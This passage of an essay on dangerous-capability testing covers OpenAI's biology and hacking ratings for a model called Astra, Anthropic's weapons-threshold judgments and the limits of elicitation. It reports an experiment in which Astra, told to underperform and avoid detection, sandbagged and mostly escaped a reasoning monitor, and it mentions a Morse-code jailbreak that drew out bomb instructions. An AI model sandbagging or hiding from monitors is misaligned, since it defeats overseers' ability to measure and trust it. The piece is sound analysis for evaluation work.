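*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI soon made the same decision about gpt-5-thinking and explained it in almost the same words.

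More than a year later, OpenAI still described its High rating for Astra in biology as precautionary. Astra scored above the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but on one of the three, Tacit Knowledge, the result depended on how refusals were scored. Astra scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 80%. With 60 questions, those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. If Astra had answered the refused questions as well as the others, it would have scored 38/44, or about 86%. A helpful-only run could have replaced this guess with a measurement. It probably wouldn't have changed the rating, because Astra passed the other two thresholds without any adjustment. OpenAI said that further laboratory trials might still change its conclusion.

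OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra to test whether the model reached the Critical level in biology. On tests where it listed both versions, it reported the better score.

| Test for the Critical threshold | Astra's best reported score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether altered viral shells will package properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
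| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. There is fairly convincing evidence that refusals weren't hiding much ability, since the helpful-only version did only slightly better on two tests and worse on another. The results are weaker evidence about other elicitation methods, which OpenAI acknowledges might bring out more ability. OpenAI also found the thresholds hard to set, and for the three newest tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Better elicitation can bring a score closer to the model's real ability, but it can't show whether 0.60 was the right threshold.

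Sandbagging could also have hidden some of Astra's ability. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra held back, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. These experiments are not evidence that Astra held back in the real biology tests, but a low score would be more reassuring if fine-tuning on good demonstrations had not raised it.

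### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical level. It had only expert judgement and preliminary results from the previous few days, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, gave the preliminary evidence as one reason for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

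OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence. Astra might have memorised the flaws in ExploitBench, so the company built a test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. When experts had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

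In this case, better testing turned a reasonable suspicion into a finding that OpenAI could defend. The safeguards the company had begun to put in place turned out to be necessary, so the testing did not spare it any precautions. If OpenAI had waited for the finding before acting, its staff would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

### Anthropic's less certain negative results

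In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

By 2026, the harder question for Anthropic was whether its models could help create novel chemical or biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-2. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". It kept the earlier Fable model's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1, the version for general use.

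Keeping those safeguards reduces the harm that an error about CB-2 could cause, because the public version already blocks much of the dangerous help. Such an error could still cause harm, because customers with direct access to Mythos 5.1 have fewer restrictions, and someone who stole the weights could try to remove the remaining ones.

Anthropic used both automated tests and tests run by people to assess the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the decision depends heavily on the tests run by people. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. Tests that take many hours of scarce experts' time are hard to repeat whenever someone finds a better way to use the model, so elicitation methods that need less expert time would help a lot here.

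Risk decisions also depend on how the threshold is defined, and Anthropic has narrowed it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old definition focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Mythos 5 without safeguards might have met that definition, since Anthropic believes that version could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

Anthropic's policy now also puts less emphasis on whether a model is above a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This is sensible when the evidence is mixed, but it makes the effect of elicitation harder to check, because outsiders can't tell how much a higher score would have changed the assessment. The summary also says Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many tests. Better elicitation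 can't raise those scores, so evaluators need harder tests.

### What better elicitation cannot settle

Once a model plainly has a capability, evaluators gain little by showing it again. After September, the important question about Astra was whether the safeguards would hold, because nobody needed a better scaffold to decide whether the model was Critical in cybersecurity.

Elicitation skills are still useful for testing safeguards, because a failed attempt to get around a safeguard, like a failed capability test, rules out only the method tried. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of ten attempts independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including filters and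 the power to close accounts. But safeguard tests, like capability tests, need testers at least as persistent as real attackers.

Better elicitation also does not measure how many people want to cause harm, and the expected number of attacks depends on that as well as on the help each attacker gets. Police and intelligence agencies may know more about this, but they will miss people who have not yet tried anything.

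Evaluators also have to think of a dangerous capability before they can elicit it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that AI systems may have abilities so different from human ones that evaluators overlook important routes to harm. Fine-tuning helps little with a kind of attack that nobody has examples of.

### Methods that also help attackers

Some elicitation methods take no skill to copy. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, a trick that anyone who read about it could have used. Researchers discovered it only after the system's release.

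Song and colleagues write that a company or country may benefit from warning others, even competitors, that a new system poses a global risk of misuse, because the others can then help reduce the risk. But methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share.

The distinction is useful, but some methods fall between the two. A scaffold built to find flaws in one kind of software helps attackers a lot, but defenders may want it for the same reason. Developers can reasonably share such a tool with trusted defenders first and publish it later, provided they keep the model on their own servers and can strengthen its safeguards in the meantime.

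### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

There is a good argument for spending less on elicitation and more on safeguards and on society's resilience, for example by fixing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Barnett and Thiergart don't think evaluations should be the main way to keep AI systems safe. A precise test is also useful only briefly if the capability it measures is about to become common. On AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones. Fixing a software flaw protects against all of these models, including those nobody has tested.

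Waiting for better evidence can also be dangerous. Song and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. A developer could use the search for a better test as an excuse to delay precautions.

Developers need to know what a model can do before they can choose sensible safeguards or tell whether those safeguards work. Overly broad restrictions make the model less useful to people who repair software or study diseases. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that evaluation results can help people agree on safety requirements, and a convincing demonstration may persuade a government to pay for resilience. Elicitation doesn't have to be expensive. A set of hacking runs may cost a few thousand dollars, though a large laboratory trial can cost almost two million.

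More elicitation is most worthwhile when a model is near a threshold and the result could change what the developer does. A clearly weak model needs only a modest test. If a closed model is almost certainly dangerous, the developer should add safeguards and spend the rest of its budget on testing them. Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after release, so even a small remaining chance of danger may be too much. A developer therefore has good reason to pay for the better test before publishing the weights.
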